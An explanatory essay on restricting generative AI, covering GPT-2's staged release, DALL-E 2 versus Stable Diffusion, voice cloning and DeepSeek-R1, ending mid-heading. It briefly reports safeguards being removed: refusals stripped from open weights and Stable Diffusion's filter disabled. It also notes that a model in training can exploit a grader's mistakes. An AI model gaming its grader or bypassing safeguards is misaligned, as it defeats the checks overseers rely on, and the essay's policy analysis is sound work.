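# Can society restrict dangerous generative AI, and can the companies that build it govern themselves?

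## What it means to restrict a generative model

A generative model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of data and produces new text, images, sound, computer code or actions. ChatGPT runs on such models, as do image generators and programs that imitate a person's voice. Some of their abilities are dangerous if misused. Since 2019, developers and governments have tried to restrict particular models by keeping them secret, giving chosen users access first, ordering a model offline, signing pledges and passing laws.

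All of these attempts raise the question of whether anyone can hold back a dangerous capability once the methods behind it are public and others can build the same thing. They also raise the question of whether the public can trust the companies that build and host the models to set the limits themselves. The two questions can have different answers. A scrupulous company may restrict access to its model while a rival releases an equivalent, and a government may enforce its law well against one company while the same capability spreads from elsewhere. Some people favour self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and check their own rules and no outside body can punish a breach. Others want external rules, which are set by a law or government order and enforced by someone other than the company. Some approaches combine the two. *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Program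 on Governance of Emerging Technologies, placed national approaches on a line from the mostly hands-off United States to command-and-control China, with the European Union's continuing dialogue between governments and companies in the middle.

### From published method to product

Most leading models are built on the transformer, a neural network design that researchers published in 2017. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of turning such a design into a working product.

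Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images or audio. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of these examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. This takes less hardware but more human labour. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters. ChatGPT, for example, is the product built around the model GPT-5.

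Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because of compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, since they are only a large file.

Safeguards are measures that aim to stop misuse. Developers put some of them inside the weights, as trained refusals, and others around the model, as filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users. Someone who receives the weights gets the refusals but not the other safeguards, which remain on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues report that people who hold the weights can remove the refusals much more easily than users of a closed model can.

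### Where a restriction can take hold

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, traces the supply chain from chip makers to end users and argues that measures become less targeted the further upstream they apply. Restrictions can be applied at seven points along the chain, and publishing the method affects these points very differently.

| Point | Who controls it | Can they take back what is already out? | Once the method is public |
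|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers and their employers | No | Only later improvements remain to withhold |
| Training data | Websites, data brokers, labelling firms, developers | Rarely: copies persist | Rivals can gather their own |
| Chips and cloud compute | A few companies and the governments over them | Chips, hardly; cloud access, at once | The main obstacle to rebuilding a large model |
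| Weights | The developer | No | Secrecy helps until someone trains an equivalent |
| Hosted access | The developer | Yes, the same day | Users can move to a substitute |
| Distribution of outputs | Social networks, marketplaces, phone companies | Partly, item by item | Still works |
| Punishment of users | Legislatures, prosecutors, courts | No: it follows the harm | Still works |

Information is hard to restrict because people can copy an algorithm or a dataset without limit, whereas a chip that one customer is fully using is unavailable to anyone else. Once a model's description is published, other groups can try to replicate the model, which means rebuilding it from that description without the original weights. Withholding everything else then only delays them for as long as the replication takes.

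Lawmakers have slightly more control over data. Illinois requires companies to obtain opt-in consent before they collect biometric data, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models after egregious misuse of data. A developer who buys data from an offshore broker may escape such rules. Developers can also choose to filter out dangerous material before training. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can protect a model against later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

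Chips are the physical bottleneck for generative AI. NVIDIA holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use. A few governments can therefore police the trade. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since late 2022, though it has changed its policy several times. A chip ban is a crude tool because it delays medical research as well as weapons work. It also gives excluded countries a reason to build their own chips, and it becomes less effective if better algorithms make a dangerous capability possible on modest hardware. Cloud companies, which rent out compute, can be more precise because they can cut off a single customer immediately.

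An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company also can't see how people use the model or make them adopt a correction. Microsoft (2025) had this problem with VibeVoice-TTS, an open model that turns text into long conversations between several speakers. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". At least one user had already copied the code and weights and put them back online.

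Bengio and colleagues still consider removing a model from hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the very largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because these models require so much compute and skill. Weights can also be stolen, although no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

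Hosted access means that people use a model through the developer's own servers, in an app or through an interface that lets other software send requests. This lets the developer update filters, watch usage patterns, revoke access or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The drawbacks, according to Commey (2026) in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, are that the provider may see its users' prompts and may exclude people through cost or eligibility rules. The developer's control is also incomplete, because a rival can acquire some of the model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

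Restrictions on outputs and on users do not depend on secrecy, so they still apply after publication, replication and open release. Curl and Rozenshtein describe social networks, marketplaces and similar platforms as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. But Facebook and Instagram take in hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, so even a low error rate means a great many mistakes, and platforms often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Free-speech law also limits restrictions in the United States, where federal courts have blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material.

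Prosecution comes later still. Criminologists find that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. This is a problem in cases that involve open weights because, as Tse and colleagues note, the developer can no longer trace misuse to its source.

### Four different goals

Someone who calls for restricting a model may want the capability never to exist, to arrive later, to be available to fewer people, or to do less harm. Voice cloning shows how much these goals differ. A voice-cloning model uses a short recording of a person to read any text aloud in that person's voice. OpenAI first developed one, Voice Engine, in late 2022. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company announced that the model needed a single 15-second sample and that it would not release the model widely for the time being.

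Preventing voice cloning would have meant stopping every competent group from building it, and upstream controls offer little help. OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model, so limits on very large clusters of chips would probably miss similar models. Speech for training is also publicly available. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning system that used real speech from openly licensed YouTube videos, and *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on public-domain audiobooks. Prevention seems realistic only where a capability needs something scarce, such as a very large training run.

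OpenAI's approach was closer to delay. It urged banks to use the time to phase out voice as proof of identity, and the public to learn how convincing fakes had become. A staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps or to selected users first, also gives others time to prepare.

How much time a delay buys, and for whom, is less obvious than it sounds. Commey treats the wait until a shut-out group finds an adequate substitute as random, with a rate of λ per year and hence an average of 1/λ years. Each independent route to a substitute has its own rate, and the rates add up:

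λ = λ(own development) + λ(theft) + λ(leaks) + λ(distillation) + λ(resold access) + λ(rival releases)

A group with many routes therefore waits less. At the illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, the attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43, so withholding the model delays the defenders longer. But release also arms opportunists who had no other route, so the defenders' longer delay alone does not make release the better choice.

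Giving defenders the model early can help if they finish preparing before attackers find a substitute. Suppose that, on average, preparing takes two years and finding a substitute takes three months. A one-year head start then works about 11 per cent of the time, and an endless one works barely more often. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones for voice cloning. Still, the calculation shows that the length of a delay is poor evidence of protection.

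Limits on who has a capability can last indefinitely and still allow some good uses. OpenAI gave Voice Engine to a small group of partners. The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project.

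Other developers set different restrictions. *Alania-2* keeps its model's weights private but lets customers clone voices on a statement of consent, and concedes that this statement is the only safeguard against misuse in the quick version of the service. T5Gemma-TTS's developers published its weights and left consent checks and watermarks to whoever deploys the model. OpenAI could therefore limit Voice Engine to chosen partners, but people without access could still clone voices with other models.

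Restrictions that limit harm accept that the capability exists. *BanglaBox* (2026) presents a Bangla voice-cloning model that puts an inaudible watermark into everything it generates so that outsiders can detect its output. However, people who run an open-weight model themselves can strip such marks. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Federal prosecutors have since charged three men over a $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026).

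Some defences need no technology. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports the advice of a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion that every family should agree on a safe word. A safe word works the same whether the scammer used a hosted service or a downloaded model, as long as the family remembers it under stress. Bengio and colleagues class such measures as societal resilience and have so far found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI.

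## GPT-2 and DALL-E 2: models held back while their methods were public

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and withheld the full version for almost nine months, although it had published a paper on how the model worked. In 2022 it restricted access to the image generator DALL-E 2, whose method it had also published. Both times, outsiders published a comparable model before OpenAI opened its own to everyone.

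### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. Given an opening, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. But it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automated production of abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

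OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, with the code for running it, and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It conceded from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models. In May it adopted a staged release policy. Meanwhile, Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

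| Version, by number of weights | When OpenAI released it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and this release. The small gap between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the final one.

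In the meantime OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research partners. One of them, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writings, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also looked for signs that people were attempting such misuse on websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

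When OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave the details in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the episode. They had found people discussing spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code for it, and those people showed little technical understanding. The discussion, which they attributed to media attention after OpenAI's announcement, had faded by mid-May. They admitted that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

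### The students who rebuilt it

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students carried out the two best-documented attempts.

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with a transformer before the project. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated it took him 200 hours and €600 to €800. The expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips, cost him nothing because a Google research programme lent him the hardware without a formal application.

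OpenAI's paper left out many details, so Leahy had to guess how quickly the training algorithm should adjust the weights at each stage, how OpenAI had applied a standard technique against overfitting, and how it had joined separate web pages into one stream of text. He also gathered his own pages, and he chose a different training algorithm because the usual one needed too much memory.

Leahy planned to publish the result on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided against it. With OpenAI's help, he also discovered that his first tests had been faulty and that his model was much worse than the original. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. His *Addendum* lists perplexities of 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2 on three standard tests, and 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 for his version.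 He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. The missing details had evidently mattered, though he thought he had since found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did much better. They had no experience of language modelling either, but they could adapt the published code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news. They reconstructed the training data from Reddit links and guessed at OpenAI's rules for filtering and cleaning it. Google again provided the chips, and *OpenGPT-2* valued the computing at about $50,000. The paper reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. The team published their model's weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did.

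The restriction therefore lasted about six months for anyone willing to accept a near-match. Compute was the scarcest thing the students needed, and Google, which controlled it, gave it to them for free. The restriction would probably have lasted longer if Google had asked what the chips were for.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into an image, on 6 April 2022. It put applicants on a waiting list and admitted them in batches. Users could access the model only through OpenAI's servers, under rules that banned violent, sexual, hateful and political images, among others. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and had tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. Filters rejected forbidden prompts, and OpenAI used software and staff to monitor for abuse. It removed the waiting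 list on 28 September.

As with GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on DALL-E 2's method. But outsiders already had another method, latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach and colleagues at the company Runway and at universities in Munich and Heidelberg had published in December 2021.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture. Earlier diffusion models mostly worked directly on pixels, so they had to run a large neural network over the whole image many times. Training a good one could take hundreds of days of processor time. Rombach and colleagues moved that work to a much smaller representation of the image, in three steps.

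First, they trained a pair of networks to compress images and restore them. The encoder turns an image x into a compact grid of numbers z, called its latent representation, and the decoder turns z back into an image that looks almost the same. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, compresses it to a grid of 64 by 64 with four numbers at each point, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The compression discards fine texture that people barely notice and keeps the shapes and layout.

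Second, they trained another network to remove noise from the compressed images. The training program takes a latent z, picks a noise level t and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √(a_t) · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy z_t, the level t and the image's caption c, and has to estimate which noise the program added. Training adjusts its weights to make the squared error as small as possible:

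error = ‖ε − estimate(z_t, t, c)‖²

To create an image, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise at each of several dozen steps, and passes the result to the decoder.

Third, they used the caption to steer the process. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and some layers in the noise-removing network let each part of the image use the words most relevant to it. At each step the program can also compare its estimates with and without the caption and exaggerate the difference, so the picture follows the caption more closely.

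The second step takes less computation because the large network handles 1/48 as many numbers on every pass, in training and in use. The image compressor needs training only once, and different models can then use it.

The start-up Stability AI paid for the computing used to train Stable Diffusion with this method. The other components were public too. The non-profit LAION had published billions of web links to captioned images, and OpenAI itself had released the text encoder. Training took 150,000 processor hours on 256 chips, and Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost at about $600,000. The finished model could run on a good home graphics card.

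Stability AI had also planned a brief staged release, starting with hosted access. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The official release followed on 22 August 2022, 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

Stable Diffusion's licence forbade various harmful uses, and the model came with a filter that blocked images it classed as sexual, though not violent ones. Stability AI could not keep the filter running on other people's computers, and users soon turned it off. Some went on to make sexual images of real people with open image models.

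Stable Diffusion was a substitute for DALL-E 2, not a copy. OpenAI kept control of DALL-E 2's weights, and its rules still applied to its own users, but someone who wanted an image that those rules prohibited could now make it elsewhere.

### Whom publication helps

During the GPT-2 debate, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford tried to work out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Both sides of the debate had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn the manufacturer first and publish the flaw later. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics replied that secrecy doesn't provide real security and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it.

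Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the analogy with software vulnerabilities is misleading. A software company can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the patch to everyone in an automatic update. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising people by voice, which no update can change. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

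Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other, and whether they have the skill and resources to use what researchers publish. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new idea helps experts most, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

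The same two tests apply to defenders, along with some others. Publication helps defenders only if a good defence exists, enough people work on it, and they can put it in place at a bearable cost. Commey later turned these considerations into the rates in his model of delay.

A state with its own AI researchers could have rebuilt GPT-2 from the paper. Withholding the weights mainly affected people with less skill or money, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect the low and middle ranks of malicious actors. OpenAI's monitoring found no sign that these people could do much with the model. The restriction therefore held back people who posed little immediate threat and did less to stop the more capable actors who worried OpenAI most.

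Defenders had no detector accurate enough to rely on. OpenAI built one that recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had estimated that a platform would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Suppose that one post in a hundred on a site is artificial and that a detector errs on 5 per cent of posts of either kind. Among a million posts, it will catch 9,500 artificial ones and wrongly flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six accusations are false. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, about nine in ten are correct. Attackers can also make detection harder by training the model further. When OpenAI did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector dropped to 76 per cent.

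Grover's developers supported publication, arguing that the best detector of machine-written text is the model that wrote it, so defenders need the weights. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this, because a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, did better than one based on a GPT-2 of similar capacity. Detectors can also learn from examples of a model's output, which help attackers very little. OpenAI had published about 250,000 such examples from each version of GPT-2 in May, giving defenders much of what they needed six months before it released the largest weights.

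The same factors make the release of Stable Diffusion look riskier. Training the model took a team of specialists and several hundred thousand dollars, but the finished model could run on a home computer, so publishing the weights added far more possible misusers than publishing the method had. Defences were also weak, since platforms can remove a fake sexual image only after they find it, and the person it depicts can do nothing to prevent it. The open weights also had large benefits for artists and researchers, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left such benefits out of their framework, which covers only security.

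The Brown students defended their release partly by arguing that others could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field can make it at once. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That question is useful in a community that can agree on a norm, but less so once a single well-funded company ignores the norm, because everyone else's restraint then delays publication only until that company publishes.

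### The case for staged release and the case against

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. The partners' research on propaganda and credibility shows that OpenAI used some of this time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued more broadly that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people may misuse what they release.

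Other developers also withheld models. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face held back their larger models, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator as large as the GPT-2 and Grover models that were already public. Anthropic returned to the idea in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. But not all developers followed this practice. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for withholding its model because he thought it wasn't dangerous. When his own team later published a large language model immediately and in full, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness.

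Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described language researchers' early reaction as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. MIT Technology Review found the field split between those who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a publicity stunt. Outsiders cannot determine OpenAI's motives, but the company's own monitoring suggests that the publicity had a drawback, because the coverage prompted people on suspect forums to start discussing misuse.

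The restriction also hindered research. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation. Partners who received the unreleased versions had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could withhold only on safety grounds. This gave the company some control over research on its own product. GPT-2 had no neutral board to decide who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed one, called a "staged release board", so that auditors would not have to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

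The benefit of the delay is hard to judge because OpenAI found almost no misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was slight. The final release offers a rough test, because anyone could use the full model from then on. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. According to Willison (2024), Clark thought the team had the right idea about what was coming, but that it is very hard to predict when such risks will arrive and how severe they will be. Clark, an early supporter of regulating large models, also concluded that power given to governments on the basis of a forecast is difficult to take back. He still supported OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

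By then the smallest GPT-2 had become easy to reproduce. Willison noted that in May 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train an equivalent model in 90 minutes for $20.

### Less published, and how much it slows others

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and it has since done so. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change. GPT-3 came with a long research paper in 2020. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and the amount of compute, and the company cited competition and safety as reasons. For later models, outsiders have to piece together information from launch posts, product pages and system cards, which are a developer's summaries of a model's abilities and risks.

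Other companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data and compute and about how people use their models. Part of the drop comes from the 2025 edition's new criteria and its addition of several secretive companies, but some of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the compute behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the most open companies in the index.

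Companies that release a model's weights no longer necessarily disclose how they built it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential of these companies, scored an average of only 30. In 2019 OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-2, describing its method but withholding the weights.

Safety is only one possible reason for companies to keep their methods secret. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists others: competitive advantage, intellectual property and exposure to lawsuits, for example over copyright. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, which is a problem for self-regulation because a company that hides a method for profit can say it is being cautious.

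How much the secrecy delays rivals is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved with the papers in hand. The best indirect evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They examined 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and split each one's score y on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning into four components:

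ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b · log(compute) + period + company + remainder

The period term captures progress that all developers share, the company term captures a particular developer's lasting advantages, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to one model. Ten times more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. A rival with enough chips could therefore come close to the frontier without knowing the leaders' methods, while knowing them would not stop a rival with too few chips from falling behind. Technique mattered much more among smaller models, where some companies matched a typical small developer's performance with up to 61 times less compute. Secrecy about methods may therefore slow groups with modest hardware the most, and these include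 most universities and most would-be misusers.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the company term includes good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as unpublished techniques. Another is that shared progress, which cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period, presumably owed something to the papers companies published and could slow if they stopped publishing.

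A more direct comparison is how long others take to catch up. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its evaluations from the previous year had put the lag at six to ten months. The Brown students published their near-match for GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI's announcement, with a paper to guide them. The GPT-2 gap and the institute's estimates measure different things. Today's rivals also have far more money than two students did, and they can learn from the outputs of hosted models. The lag might be shorter if the leading companies published everything, but there is little sign so far that publishing less has given them more time than OpenAI had in 2019.

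## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of open-weight models

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which helps greatly with mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw working from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. DeepSeek published both a training method and the model's weights, under a licence that lets anyone modify the model, sell it or train other models on its output.

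Stable Diffusion's developers had already released both for an image model, and DeepSeek did the same for one of the strongest language models of its time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 appeared 130 days after the first closed model with an equal score.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started with its own pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. In the first experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained this model on problems whose answers a program could check, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. It gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to grade the answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

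The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, repeats four steps. The model writes several answers to the same problem. The checking program gives each answer a score r, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Finally, it adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far the probabilities can move in one step and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

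Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success than from a common one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

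An older algorithm trains a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should do. DeepSeek replaces that network with a group average, which saves memory and computation. But the starting model must already solve some of the problems some of the time, so the results depend heavily on how strong it is.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students, the experimental model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. It then trained the model by trial and error as before, used it to generate a large set of new solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, retrained the base model on all of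 them and finished with another round of trial and error. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for the full version of OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek reported in the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 that this reasoning training cost $294,000. The base model had cost about $5.6 million to train at chip rental prices, and neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the American export rules of the time.

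### What small groups rebuilt

DeepSeek did not release its training data or code. Other groups still reproduced parts of the work within days, mostly by applying the method to Qwen, a family of smaller open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first, TinyZero, came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, four days after R1. SimpleRL, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, followed a day later. In February, Berkeley researchers released DeepScaleR, and Hugging Face published the first results of Open R1, its project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

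| Project | Starting model | Cost or scale | Result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen, 3 billion weights | Under $30 | Model learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle | Skills beyond simple arithmetic tasks |
| SimpleRL | Qwen for mathematics, 7 billion | 8,000 problems | AIME score rose from 17 to 33 per cent | R1's level and its range of subjects |
| DeepScaleR | A small model that DeepSeek had made from R1, 1.5 billion | About $4,500 | AIME score rose from 29 to 43 per cent, above o1-preview | Independence from R1, and subjects other than mathematics |
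| Open R1 | Qwen for mathematics, 7 billion | 220,000 problems with solutions by R1 | Came close to DeepSeek's own small model of that size | The full-size model |

These groups showed that R1's central method worked outside DeepSeek, on small models and for little money, if someone else had already paid for the pre-training. None of them rebuilt R1 itself. In TinyZero's experiments, a model with 0.5 billion weights only guessed at the puzzle, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to search for a solution.

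Some of the gains may also be due more to Qwen than to the method. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen had apparently picked up useful habits during pre-training that almost any further training of this kind brings out. A replication on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on other models.

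Unlike Leahy with GPT-2, R1's imitators could run the full-size original, study its working and use it as a teacher.

### Distillation, with and without permission

DeepSeek was the first to train other models on R1's output. Along with R1, it released six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, four based on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. It made them by distillation, training each one to predict, word by word, the 800,000 examples from the last stage of R1's own training, most of which R1 had written.

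The smallest of the six scored 28.9 per cent on the AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent, more than OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher model, it scored only 47 per cent. Once a strong reasoning model exists, training a small model on its reasoning can therefore improve the small model more than repeating the strong model's own training process. The smallest distilled models could run on an ordinary laptop, so people could use part of R1's ability on home computers from the day of its release.

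R1's licence allows distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI and other closed developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but a customer can break this rule without access to the weights. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. DeepSeek said during *Nature*'s peer review that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the base model contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

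The dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

These counts do not measure how much the Chinese models gained, because a small number of well-chosen exchanges can matter. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with solutions from a Google reasoning model. Its AIME score rose from 27 to 50 per cent after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. But the TinyZero and SimpleRL projects trained models to reason without a teacher model, so a competent group can reproduce the basic technique without copying anyone's outputs.

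Distillation probably helps rivals catch up sooner and makes the last stage of catching up cheaper, but it seems unlikely to fully explain a model such as R1. If that is right, developers who block suspicious accounts could extend their lead somewhat but not make it permanent.

### How far open-weight models trail

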